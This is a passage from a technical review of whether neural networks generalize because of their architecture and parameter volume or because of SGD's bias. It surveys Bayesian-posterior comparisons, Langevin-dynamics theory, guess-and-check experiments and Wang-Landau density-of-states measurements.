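In this task the NNGP is a poor stand-in for the posterior of a finite network. That weakens the argument of Mingard and colleagues, which relied on the NNGP for all but the smallest networks. It also weakens the critics' argument, because SGD could differ from the NNGP simply because the finite-width posterior does, and not because of any special property of SGD. The experiment can't settle which explanation is right, since its sampler also follows gradients. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) adds theoretical support for distinguishing the posterior from the NNGP, reporting feature-learning effects that the Bayesian posterior has and the NNGP lacks in calculations for a network with one hidden layer and a single input.

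It is less clear whether such effects matter for ordinary images. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) measured the value of learned features as the test error of the NTK minus that of the trained network. Their artificial targets were staircase functions, which are sums of products that add new inputs one step at a time, such as x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, and multi-index functions, which depend on only a few directions in the input space. On both, the trained networks beat the NTK by orders of magnitude with more than about 1,000 training examples. On CIFAR-10, a wide convolutional network and its NTK improved at a similar rate up to about 10,000 examples.

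Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 training images in most of their experiments, and their image tasks were easier than CIFAR-10. Learned features may offer little advantage under these conditions, in which case a method with fixed features would match SGD anyway.

But a large change in the features doesn't guarantee better generalization. Göring and colleagues trained networks on correct labels and on shuffled ones. On CIFAR-10, the NTK changed about as much in both cases. On the staircase functions, it changed more with correct labels, but rescaling the network's output removed that difference with little effect on the test error. So evidence that SGD changes a network's features doesn't by itself show that SGD improves on the posterior.

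### What to assume about larger networks

Defenders of the architectural claim propose treating it as the null hypothesis until someone can test larger networks directly. They point out that the posterior matches SGD fairly well wherever researchers have compared the two directly, and that bounds calculated from the architecture alone predict many of the differences in error between larger networks. They also argue that a change of mechanism at larger scale would need an explanation. Critics accept much of the small-scale evidence and agree that architecture usually matters more than the choice between SGD and Adam. But they think using any local search at all, instead of drawing parameters at random, could have a large effect.

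The null hypothesis is reasonable for wide networks on easy image tasks. It is much less certain for networks that depend on learned features, because the main evidence comes from the NNGP, which does not learn features. A better test would compare SGD with the posterior of a finite network, on a task where trained networks clearly outperform their kernels. Researchers have tried to sample such posteriors with Monte Carlo methods, and Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that one of these studies found larger differences from SGD than the NNGP comparisons did.

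## Whether the motion of SGD samples the posterior

The claim that SGD acts as a Bayesian sampler can mean two things. One is that, over many runs, training ends at each function about as often as the posterior would produce it, which the previous section tested with counts. The other is that the noise from random batches moves the parameters around during training so that they visit each region of parameter space in proportion to its posterior probability. If this were true, a single long run would yield posterior samples from any starting point, and the agreement between SGD and the posterior would follow from a theorem.

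### Langevin dynamics

The theorem comes from physics, where it describes a particle that rolls downhill while random collisions knock it about. For a network, Langevin dynamics repeats the step

θ_new = θ − h∇C(θ) + √(2hT) z

where C is the cost to reduce, h is a small step size, T is the temperature, and z is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one per parameter. After enough steps, the probability density at θ becomes proportional to e^(−C(θ)/T).

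This is easy to check with one parameter and C = aθ²/2. Each step multiplies θ by 1 − ha, which lowers its variance v by about 2hav, and the noise raises the variance by 2hT. The two effects balance at v = T/a, which is the variance of a Gaussian with density proportional to e^(−aθ²/(2T)).

To sample from a posterior, we set T = 1 and let C be the negative logarithm of the posterior density. C is then the cross-entropy summed over the training set, plus a term from the prior (for a Gaussian prior, a penalty on large weights). This posterior weights every parameter setting by the probability that the network gives to the training labels, whereas P_B(f|S) discards settings that do not fit them.

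Smith and Le (2017) point out in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that, with this kind of motion, the long-run chance of finding the parameters in a given valley of the cost is proportional to the integral of e^(−C) over that valley, which favours wide valleys. If two valleys are equally deep but one has a curvature of 1 and the other of 100, the wide one is ten times as probable. If they differ this much in each of 20 directions, it is 10^20 times as probable. Such motion would favour large volumes even if it started in a small one.

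### Learning rate and batch size as a temperature

Let B be the batch size and m the number of training examples, and suppose that the gradient for a single example varies around the average with variance b² in every direction. A step with learning rate η then has noise of variance η²b²/B. On the scale of the summed cost, the step size is h = η/m, so a Langevin step would have noise of variance 2ηT/m. Setting the two equal gives an effective temperature of

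T = ηmb² / (2B)

Smith and Le call the factor ηm/B the noise scale. More exactly, it is η(m/B − 1), which is zero when the batch is the whole training set. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, divides the noise scale by one minus the momentum coefficient, so the common setting of 0.9 makes it ten times as large. In their experiments on a small network, the batch size with the best test accuracy rose in proportion to the learning rate, as expected if the two affect accuracy through the noise scale. This shows that the amount of noise affects test accuracy, but not that SGD samples from the posterior.

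Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when SGD approximately samples the posterior. They kept the learning rate constant and assumed small steps, Gaussian noise with constant covariance, and a quadratic loss around a minimum. Under these assumptions, SGD's parameters settle into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum, and they calculated the learning rate that brings this distribution closest to the posterior. If the variance of the gradient noise from a single example averages 1 across the parameters, the best learning rate for a batch size of 100 and 50,000 training examples is 2 × 100/50,000, or 0.004. At a learning rate of 0.1, the effective temperature would be 25, compared with 1 for the posterior.

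A single learning rate cannot correct for noise that differs between directions. Suppose two parameters have independent effects on the loss, and b² is 1.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. The best learning rate gives an average temperature of 1, but the first parameter is at 1.9 and the second at 0.1. Mandt and colleagues proved that SGD samples the exact posterior if one multiplies each step by a suitably scaled inverse of the noise covariance matrix. For a network with a million parameters, that matrix has 10^12 entries, and it is invertible only if there is noise in every direction.

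Mandt and colleagues found that the distribution of SGD's iterates could come close to the posterior in linear and logistic regression, where the loss has a single valley. In a network whose loss has many valleys, their theory describes SGD's motion within one of them but does not determine which one it enters. They concede that their assumptions often fail during the early search, and that the time needed to escape a valley typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. In Langevin dynamics, raising the barrier by an amount equal to ten times the temperature makes the average escape time about 22,000 times as long.

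### How SGD's noise differs

Smith and Le themselves note that the noise in SGD varies with direction and with the parameters. In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) found that the rank of the noise covariance was only 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The noise was therefore negligible, and the effective temperature close to zero, in nearly all directions.

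They also proved that, if SGD has a unique steady state and meets a further condition borrowed from thermodynamics, it settles into a distribution proportional to e^(−Φ/τ), where τ = η/(2B) and Φ depends on the architecture and the data. Φ equals the training loss only if the noise is constant and the same in all directions. Otherwise, SGD does not sample from the posterior for the training loss.

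Unequal noise also adds a circulating motion. A particle at equilibrium is as likely to travel a path in one direction as in the other, but SGD should tend to move in loops. To test this, Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 epochs and recorded the weights after each epoch. The weights oscillated slowly and stayed correlated over long periods. I think this is weaker evidence than the measurements of rank, because the oscillations did not form sharp peaks in the frequency spectrum and ordinary Langevin dynamics can also produce long correlations in flat directions.

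Chaudhari and Soatto conclude that SGD generalizes well because it is out of equilibrium. Their evidence is that small batches and high learning rates strengthen the out-of-equilibrium effects and also tend to accompany good generalization. This is a correlation, and it does not separate the effect of the noise's shape from the effect of its size.

The noise can also disappear. Its covariance measures how much the gradients of individual examples differ from their average. If a network with squared loss matches every training target exactly, all these gradients are zero and SGD stops, while Langevin dynamics would keep exploring other networks that fit the data. With cross-entropy the gradients never quite reach zero, but they shrink as the network becomes more confident in the correct labels, so how much the noise fades depends on how far training goes. In Chaudhari and Soatto's networks,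 the sizes of the noise components were almost the same at 20%, 40% and 100% of training, so the noise had not yet faded in those runs.

Short training times are a further obstacle. Mingard and colleagues warn that the comparison with statistical mechanics may hold only on "prohibitively long time-scales", and they usually stopped training as soon as the network fit the training data. Chaudhari and Soatto also acknowledge that practitioners train deep networks for only a few epochs.

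### Sampling finite networks directly

If SGD does not sample the posterior, its predictions might be better or worse than those of networks sampled from it. Two groups tested this using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that take random steps through parameter space, designed so that the points visited follow a chosen distribution. Both groups averaged the predictions of many sampled networks, as Bayesian statistics recommends.

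Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled network weights using Langevin dynamics with momentum and small-batch gradients. They tested a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10 and a network combining convolutional and LSTM layers on the IMDb film reviews. At temperature T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than a single SGD-trained network's. Lowering the temperature improved them. On CIFAR-10, both accuracy and cross-entropy were much better below T = 1/10, and the averaged predictions still beat SGD at T = 1/10,000. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

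A posterior with T below 1 is called a cold posterior. Cooling to T = 1/10 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. Bayesian theory gives no reason to do this, but many researchers were already doing it, some by accident. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

To check whether their sampler was at fault, they tested it on artificial data drawn from the model itself. It agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a more exact method, and both worked best at T = 1. This made a sampler error less likely but did not rule one out for the larger networks.

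Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on practical networks. HMC treats the parameters as a particle sliding over the loss surface, simulates its motion over a long distance, and then accepts or rejects the new position to correct for simulation error. Every gradient uses the whole training set, so there is no batch noise. A single sample could take tens of thousands of epochs, and the main runs used 512 of Google's specialized processors. The networks were similar to those of Wenzel and colleagues, but the ResNet-20 had smoother activation functions and different normalization.

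This time the averaged predictions of the posterior at T = 1 beat those of standard training and of deep ensembles, which average several networks trained separately with SGD. Cooling was not needed for near-optimal results. Izmailov and colleagues had left out data augmentation, and they describe the cold-posterior effect as largely an artifact of it. A possible reason is that altered copies of an image add information that the formula for the posterior leaves out, and cooling gives the data more weight. Augmentation is used mainly for images, so it is a less obvious explanation for the results on film reviews.

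Separate HMC runs gave similar predictions even though some of their weights differed widely. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDb showed little sign of disagreement between runs under a standard test. The sampler seems to have covered the posterior over functions fairly well without covering all the possible parameter settings. Changing the width or shape of the prior on the weights had little effect on the predictions. Izmailov and colleagues take this as a sign that architecture matters more than the exact distribution of the weights.

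These results do not show that SGD samples the posterior. Deep ensembles, which combine networks trained in the ordinary way from several random starts, predicted different probabilities from HMC. But their predictions were about as close to HMC's as those of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to SGD so that it will approximately sample the posterior.

More explanations of the cold-posterior effect appeared after 2021. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) cites papers that consider data augmentation, the selection of clean examples for datasets, and poorly chosen priors as possible causes. One of these papers argues in its title that the effect occurs only with underfitting, which means that networks sampled at T = 1 fit the training data too loosely.

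Underfitting would also limit the cold-posterior effect as evidence about the architectural claim. The posterior at T = 1 may include many networks that make training errors, which P_B(f|S) excludes, so poor predictions at T = 1 need not mean poor predictions from P_B(f|S). Mingard and colleagues describe their condition, that a network get every training label right, as a kind of low-temperature version of cross-entropy. The resemblance is loose, because cooling to T = 0 leaves only the parameters with the lowest loss, not all the networks that fit the data.

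Guess and check returns one network, while HMC averages the predictions of many. An average usually predicts better than a single network, so HMC's success does not show that a single posterior draw would match a single SGD run. Averaging should also have given the posterior an advantage in the experiments by Wenzel and colleagues, which makes their poor result at T = 1 more striking.

### Generalization before equilibrium

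More recent theory asks whether noisy training generalizes even if it never reaches equilibrium. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, proved a bound that holds at every moment of training. They assumed infinitely small steps, noise that is equal in all directions, and either a bounded range for the parameters or a weight penalty that matches the random initialization. With T defined as above, the average gap between test error and training error is then at most

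√[ L₀/(2T) + ln(1/δ)/(2m) ]

where L₀ is the average loss per example of the untrained network, and the bound fails for at most a fraction δ of training sets. Neither the number of parameters nor the length of training appears in it.

The proof uses a generalized second law of thermodynamics, by which the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the parameter distribution from the equilibrium distribution never increases during training. It follows that the parameter distribution's divergence from the random initialization never exceeds mL₀/T. This limits how much detail from the training set the parameters can contain, and a PAC-Bayes bound converts the divergence into a limit on the generalization gap.

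In a two-class problem, L₀ is about 0.7. With plenty of data, the theorem then limits the gap to about 19 percentage points at T = 10. At T = 1, which corresponds to the exact posterior, the limit is 59 points, which is useless because guessing gives an error of 50%. At T = 1/10, the limit is above 100 points. The theorem is therefore uninformative at the low temperatures where Wenzel and colleagues got their best predictions.

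A small gap between training and test error does not guarantee a low test error either. If the labels are random, enough noise prevents the network from fitting them, so both errors stay high. In small experiments on two-class image tasks and a parity problem, Harel and colleagues found noise levels at which the bound and the training error added up to less than 50%, though the bound was not tight.

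Harel and colleagues leave SGD's own noise to future work. Noise confined to a few directions may restrict the parameters to a thin surface, where the divergence can become infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Large steps are also a problem. Harel and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Azizian and colleagues in which SGD's long-run distribution resembles that of Langevin dynamics but also depends on the step size and the shape of the loss surface.

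### Random starts instead of random motion

The evidence suggests that the motion of ordinary SGD does not sample the posterior. The noise has the wrong shape, and training usually ends before SGD reaches a steady state. But SGD can still end at functions with roughly their posterior frequency because the initial weights are also random. In the previous section's linear regression example, they are the only source of randomness. Mingard and colleagues' argument from basins of attraction does not require a steady state either.

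At equilibrium, Langevin dynamics would sample the posterior for any network and from any starting point. This guarantee doesn't hold without equilibrium, because the result can then depend on the initial weights, the loss and when training stops. Researchers therefore have to measure how closely SGD matches the posterior in each setting.

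## Guess-and-check experiments on small training sets

Guess and check draws exact samples from the posterior of an ordinary finite network, without an infinite-width approximation or a Markov chain that may not have run long enough. However, it requires a lot of computation. Finding one network that fits random two-class labels takes about 65,536 guesses for 16 examples and billions for 32. With ten classes, it takes about ten billion guesses for just ten examples. A comparison needs hundreds or thousands of such networks.

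Simplicity bias can make real labels easier to fit than random ones. It can also make real labels harder to fit, because a network that gives every input the same label never fits a training set that contains both classes.

### Comparing networks with the same loss

In a 2023 ICLR paper, Chiang and colleagues asked whether networks generalize without the properties that researchers usually credit to gradient-based training. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. According to the slides of *Loss landscape is all you need*, a talk by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, the network had more than 10,000 parameters and learned to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images from between 2 and 32 training examples. For guess and check, they drew every parameter uniformly between −1 and 1.

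Once a ReLU network fits the training data, scaling up its weights lowers the loss without changing any predicted label. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled each layer's weights to a standard length before calculating the loss. They then sorted the networks into bins by this normalized loss and compared the two methods' test accuracies within each bin.

Within the bins, guess and check and SGD had very similar test accuracy. Accuracy rose as the normalized loss fell, even though every network fitted the training data perfectly. Chiang and colleagues concluded that volume alone lets networks generalize from small training sets, and that the optimizer's bias is secondary.

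They also acknowledged that SGD would do "much much better" without the bins, because most of the networks that guess and check finds have a high normalized loss. If SGD helps by finding networks with a low normalized loss, comparing networks at equal loss removes that help, so the experiment shows only that networks with the same normalized loss predict about equally well however one finds them. The volume hypothesis is about all networks that fit the training data, weighted by volume, and those with a low normalized loss make up only a small part of that volume.

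Chiang and colleagues also tried two gradient-free searches that can handle more data. Pattern Search changes one parameter at a time, and Random Greedy Search tries random points near the best solution so far. With 100 to 1,000 training images from all ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, both had similar accuracy to SGD. Chiang and colleagues then compared Pattern Search with SGD on two few-shot benchmarks, training a 12-layer ResNet on five examples per class.

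They accept that these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis. Both searches move step by step towards lower loss, so they can end in regions that random sampling would almost never reach. The results suggest that gradients are not essential, but leave open whether local search of any kind does better than drawing parameters at random.

### Initial weights that stop SGD early

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with eight images of the digit 0 and eight of the digit 7. With each method, they produced 2,000 LeNets that fit these images, and tested them on 2,008 others. SGD ran for 60 epochs with cross-entropy loss, a fixed learning rate and batches of two images. They then changed the distribution of the initial weights.

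Chiang and colleagues used weights between −1 and 1 for SGD as well as for guess and check. Practitioners normally use Kaiming initialization, which gives smaller weights to units with more inputs so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. In a further test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from 500 networks that guess and check had found.

| Starting point for SGD | Mean test accuracy, SGD | Mean test accuracy, guess and check |
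|---|---|---|
| Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 | 83.6% | 82.8% |
| Kaiming initialization | 96.3% | Similar to the row above |
| Networks already found by guess and check | 95% | 82.5% |

The size of the initial weights affects SGD through the following steps:

1. Suppose we make every weight in the five-layer LeNet five times as large. Ignoring bias terms, each layer then multiplies the signal by an extra factor of five, so the final outputs are 5^5 = 3,125 times as large. Every image keeps its label, so guess and check accepts the same networks as before.
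2. Let z be the output for the correct class minus the output for the wrong one. The cross-entropy loss for the image is log(1 + e^−z), and its slope with respect to z is −1/(1 + e^z). If the network is badly wrong about an image, z is far below zero and the slope is close to −1, so SGD corrects the mistake at either scale.
3. Once the label is correct, the scale matters. At z = 0.1 the slope is about −0.48, and SGD keeps moving the decision boundary (where the label changes) away from the image. In the network with larger weights, z would be about 312 and the slope smaller than 10^−135 in size, which is zero for practical purposes.
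4. SGD with large weights therefore nearly stops once it fits the data. It often leaves the boundary close to some of the training images, so the network may mislabel similar images in the test set.

Peleg and Hein checked this explanation by recording the size of the gradient during training. With initial weights between −1 and 1, the gradient collapsed early. With Kaiming initialization, or with initial weights between −0.2 and 0.2, SGD kept improving the network.

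The comparison between the ranges ±1 and ±0.2 is especially informative because the second set of weights is the first divided by five. Apart from the effect of bias terms, random networks compute each function equally often in both cases, so the prior P(f) and the posterior P_B(f|S) are the same. But P_SGD(f|S) changes enough to raise the average test accuracy considerably, so the posterior alone cannot determine how well SGD generalizes. The argument is not exact for these LeNets, which have bias terms, but the accuracy of guess and check was similar for every distribution that Peleg and Hein tried.

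The last row of the table supports a similar conclusion without changing the initial distribution. SGD started from networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted the training data, yet it improved nearly all of them and raised their average accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. If networks this accurate filled most of the fitting volume, guess and check would usually have found them. SGD must therefore have moved from typical fitting networks to a small region of more accurate ones. The final networks were about as accurate as those SGD reached from ordinary random weights.

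Lower loss explained only part of SGD's advantage. After one epoch from a Kaiming initialization, networks trained with SGD had a similar range of normalized losses to those found by guess and check, but their average accuracy was higher within each loss bin.

The two groups' results are not fully consistent. Peleg and Hein found almost equal average accuracy with weights between −1 and 1, whereas Chiang and colleagues said that SGD would do much better without the bins. The two groups' SGD runs probably differed in other ways too, so the initial weights may not fully explain the original agreement. In their 2026 account of the dispute, Pakman and colleagues cite Peleg and Hein's explanation and mention no reply from Chiang and colleagues.

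How much credit the architecture gets for the accuracy depends on the measure. Guess and check scores about 33 percentage points above chance, and properly initialized SGD adds another 13.5, so the optimizer is secondary by that measure. But SGD also cuts the error from 17.2% to 3.7%, a reduction of more than three quarters, which would matter to most people who use such a classifier.

A training set of 16 images is also a hard test for the architectural explanation. The earlier bound for a single function implies, with 90% confidence, that a function with a prior probability of one in a thousand that fits 16 examples has an error of at most 58%. That limit is worse than chance, so the bound gives no reason to expect guess and check to predict accurately with so few examples. The method's poor results here are compatible with good results on larger training sets.

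### Disagreement over the normalized loss

Both groups wanted a loss that reflects how far the training images lie from the decision boundary and ignores the overall scale of the weights. Let g(x) be the difference between the network's two outputs for image x, so that the boundary is where g(x) = 0. Chiang and colleagues in effect replaced g(x) in the loss with

γ(x) = g(x) / (‖W₁‖_F × ‖W₂‖_F × … × ‖W_L‖_F)

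where W₁ to W_L are the weights of the L layers and ‖W‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a layer. Peleg and Hein proposed

ρ(x) = g(x) / Lip(g)

where Lip(g), the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which g can change as the image changes. This version has a direct geometric meaning. If x′ is any point on the boundary, then g(x′) = 0, and

|g(x)| = |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ Lip(g) × (distance from x to x′)

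The size of ρ(x) is therefore at most the distance from x to the boundary, which is the geometric margin. Computing Lip(g) exactly is hard, so Peleg and Hein used the steepest slope they found at any training or test image. The true Lip(g) may be higher, so their estimate is not guaranteed to be at most the geometric margin.

The product of Frobenius norms is never smaller than Lip(g), but it can be much larger, and the excess tends to grow with width. A layer that passes on k values unchanged does not stretch the difference between two images, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its Frobenius norm is √k. For three such layers, the product of the norms is 1,000 when k is 100 and 8,000 when k is 400. The wider network has the same geometric margin, but its γ(x) is an eighth as large, so its normalized loss is higher.

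A wider network may then need a larger true margin to fall in the same bin as a narrow one. If so, a comparison within the bin compares ordinary narrow networks with unusually good wide ones, and width seems to help even if it makes no difference on average.

Chiang and colleagues found that wider networks did better under guess and check within the same bin, and concluded that width increases the volume of good solutions. Peleg and Hein saw the same trend with the Frobenius normalization, but with their own normalization, guess-and-check accuracy within a bin fell as width increased. Some bins also contained no networks of a given width, so that width could not be compared with others there.

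Peleg and Hein think their normalization is more accurate than the Frobenius normalization, but they base their main conclusions on the average test accuracy of all networks that fit the training data, which does not depend on either normalization. They accept the Frobenius normalization for comparing networks with the same architecture. Their finding about initial weights holds with both normalizations.

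### The effects of width and depth

Peleg and Hein tested wider and deeper versions of LeNet, a five-layer fully connected network and a small ResNet. The main tasks were telling 0s from 7s in MNIST, with up to 32 training images, and birds from ships in CIFAR-10, with up to 24. For each method and training set size, they collected 100 networks that fit the training data, and they repeated the experiment with four sets of training images.

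| | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, SGD | Improves | Stays the same or falls |
| Test accuracy, guess and check | Almost unchanged | Falls |
| Chance that a random network fits the training data | Almost unchanged | Falls |
| Estimated geometric margin | Rises strongly for SGD, slightly for guess and check | Falls for both |

The MNIST versions of LeNet ranged from 269 parameters at the narrowest to 43,746 at the widest, and even the narrowest could fit the training sets. Guess and check improved slightly with width in only one case, LeNet on CIFAR-10, and stopped improving at a third of the full width. Extra parameters therefore did not cause overfitting under random sampling, but apart from that one case they did not help either.

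This agrees with the NNGP limit. Once a network is wide enough that its prior stops changing, the prior cannot explain why SGD keeps improving. For matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network, Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check gets worse as width increases.

Narrow networks can represent good solutions too. When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest network on 400 images, it fitted them all and reached much higher accuracy. The same weights would also fit any subset of those images, but SGD did not find such weights when trained on only a subset. Peleg and Hein ask whether a different optimizer could find them, and whether today's very wide networks are necessary or merely suit the optimizers in use.

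To test the effect of depth, Peleg and Hein started with LeNet at a third of its full width, with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, and repeatedly removed the largest layer. This shrank the MNIST version from 4,753 parameters to 198. Guess and check consistently did worse with more layers. SGD still did well with the extra layers on easy tasks such as 0 against 7, but its accuracy also fell on harder ones, such as 3 against 5 or the CIFAR-10 pairs. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture because the two methods followed a similar trend.

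They take the lower chance of fitting as a sign that deeper networks produce more complex functions. But deeper random ReLU networks are also more often constant, so the chance of fitting could fall because more of them are too simple. One would have to measure the functions' complexity directly to tell these explanations apart.

Peleg and Hein claim that any benefit or harm from depth comes mainly from the architecture, while the benefit from width comes from SGD. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general. Deeper networks often generalize very well when there is enough data. Peleg and Hein speculate that the same would be true of guess and check, but testing this would take too much compute.

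Chiang and colleagues also ran both comparisons with 128 training images of the digits 0 and 7 and found the same trends. With random labels, finding one network that fit them all would have taken about 3.4 × 10^38 guesses, far more than any computer could make. Random networks must therefore separate these two digits far more often than they match an arbitrary labeling, which is direct evidence that the prior suits this task. Few tasks are this easy, though, and Chiang and colleagues left open whether the volume hypothesis holds for large training sets.

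## Counting fitting networks by test accuracy on larger training sets

Guess and check is impractical for training sets of several hundred images. Physicists have a similar problem when they count the arrangements of a material's atoms that have a very unusual energy. Their methods can measure these counts without waiting for a random guess to produce such an arrangement.

For networks, these methods estimate the density of states g(A, Q), the number or volume of parameter settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. When A is 100%, dividing g(A, Q) by its total over all Q gives the probability that guess and check would return a network with test accuracy Q. Even tiny networks have too many settings to list. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, consider a single unit with 100 weights, each either −1 or +1. Checking all 2^100 settings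 at one per nanosecond would take more than 10^13 years.

### The Wang-Landau algorithm

Wang and Landau, in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm*, introduced the most widely used of these methods in 2001. Suppose we already knew g, and took a random walk through parameter space that visited each network with probability proportional to 1/g(A, Q). There are g(A, Q) networks with each pair of accuracies, so every pair would get the same share of visits, however rare it was. Since g is unknown, the algorithm starts with g = 1 everywhere and corrects this estimate during the walk. For a network with weights of −1 and +1, each step goes as follows:

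1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights.
2. Measure the accuracies A′ and Q′ of the changed network.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise go back to the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.718, and add one to that pair's count of visits.

If the walk visits the same pair twenty times in a row, that pair's estimate rises by a factor of 485 million. The walk then accepts any move to a pair it has not yet visited. Moving there raises the new pair's estimate to e, so the walk accepts the move back with a probability of only about one in 178 million. Most random flips lead to the most common kinds of network, so those end up with the highest estimates.

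The program periodically checks whether the counts are roughly equal, for example whether the least-visited pair has more than 80% of the average count. If they are, it resets the counts to zero and replaces f with its square root, which makes later corrections smaller. Pakman and colleagues stopped when a single visit changed an estimate by less than 0.001%.

Each step of the walk depends on the test labels. This would be cheating in a training method, but it is harmless here because the walk is used only for measurement. If the walk covers just part of the range of accuracies, it gives only the ratios between values of g. These ratios show which test accuracy is most common among fitting networks, but not how rare fitting networks are.

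The main risk is that the walk has not run long enough. *Random matrix ensembles*, a 2013 physics paper, warns that walks over two quantities at once usually need a lot of computation and have trouble converging. Pakman and colleagues therefore divided the range of accuracies into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each, and swapped networks between neighbouring walks.

### Small networks where random sampling beats training

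Ge Zhang (2022) used the algorithm on a toy problem in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*. The training set was 40 points in the plane, half black and half red, forming the two arms of a spiral. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight ReLU units. An unlimited parameter space has infinite volume, so Zhang kept every parameter between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the number of units per layer.

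For each level of training loss, he averaged test accuracy over all networks at that level, weighted by volume. He compared this equilibrium accuracy with the test accuracy of 100 networks trained to about the same loss with Adam, using the full training set at every step. Random sampling did better than the optimizer. The equilibrium accuracy was 83% to 87%, depending on the network and the length of training, compared with 71% to 78% for the trained networks.

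Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this to harder tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025; final version in npj Artificial Intelligence, April 2026). "Entropy" here means the logarithm of volume, and a high-entropy advantage means the networks occupying the most volume at a given training loss predict better than SGD-trained ones. For the larger networks, the team replaced the random flips with simulated molecular motion, which uses gradients to move all the parameters at once but still measures volume.

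| Task | Training examples | Parameters | Sampled networks compared with SGD at low training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-colour spiral | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Much more accurate in all eight experiments |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Lower test loss |
| MNIST digits | 250 | 362 | More accurate |
| CIFAR-10 images | 2,500 | 43,604 | Clearly more accurate |
| Electronic properties of polymers | About 450 | 38,501 | Slightly lower test loss, or about equal |

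In the polymer task, they sampled only the last part of a language model trained on chemical formulas, and kept the rest fixed.

The advantage shrank as the networks widened. Yang and colleagues varied the width of two hidden layers from 30 to 1,000 units on a regression version of the spiral task with 250 training points, and compared against Adam because SGD did much worse. The advantage had vanished at a width of 1,000, where the network has over a million parameters. Three of the other tasks showed the same trend. This trend is compatible with the volume hypothesis, which only requires typical fitting networks to generalize well. It also agrees with the earlier finding that SGD and the posterior give similar results in very wide networks.

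Both comparisons hold the training loss fixed. Like the loss bins of Chiang and colleagues, this gives random sampling some of the benefit an optimizer would otherwise have to provide. In the MNIST experiment, for example, the most common test accuracy rose as the training loss fell from about 0.37 to about 0.02. Zhang also ran an analysis that required only 100% training accuracy, but did not compare the result with trained networks.

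Members of the same group have also found cases where the optimizer's implicit bias is harmful, in studies of grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it begins to generalize. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports an even larger high-entropy advantage in this setting. The proposed reason is that gradient-based training reduces the loss too quickly and traps the network among solutions that generalize badly, much as a liquid cooled too fast becomes a glass. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), sampled and trained networks that had mastered modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) then had to memorize noisy examples. The sampled networks kept a test accuracy of about 95% on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, fell to about 75%.

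### From 30 to 600 training images

Peleg and Hein, however, found that SGD clearly beat guess and check with 16 images. Pakman and colleagues suspected that training set size explained the conflict, and measured the density of states for 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with all ten classes equally represented.

Every weight in their networks is −1 or +1, so the prior is uniform over a finite number of networks and nobody has to choose a range for the weights. The base network has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. A deeper version adds a second convolutional layer (76,282 weights), and a wider one doubles the hidden units (151,862 weights). Each proposed change flipped between three and nine weights. The runs with 300 or 600 images took between 274 and 645 hours, because every step required testing the network on the full training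 and test sets.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot train weights restricted to −1 and +1, because a small step would move them off those values. Pakman and colleagues used BinaryConnect, which computes the network's outputs with binary weights but accumulates the small updates in real-valued copies. They ran it with the Adam update rule, once with the full training set at every step and once with small batches.

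The table gives the test accuracy of the base network. "Sampled" is the accuracy at which the density of fitting networks peaks. The last column gives the range of differences between full-batch training and sampling across all three networks.

| Dataset | Training images | Sampled | Trained, full batch | Trained, small batches | Full-batch advantage in points, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
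| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 25.7 to 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 8.3 to 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 11.9 to 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 21.2 to 27.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 11.3 to 15.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 5.4 to 11.5 |

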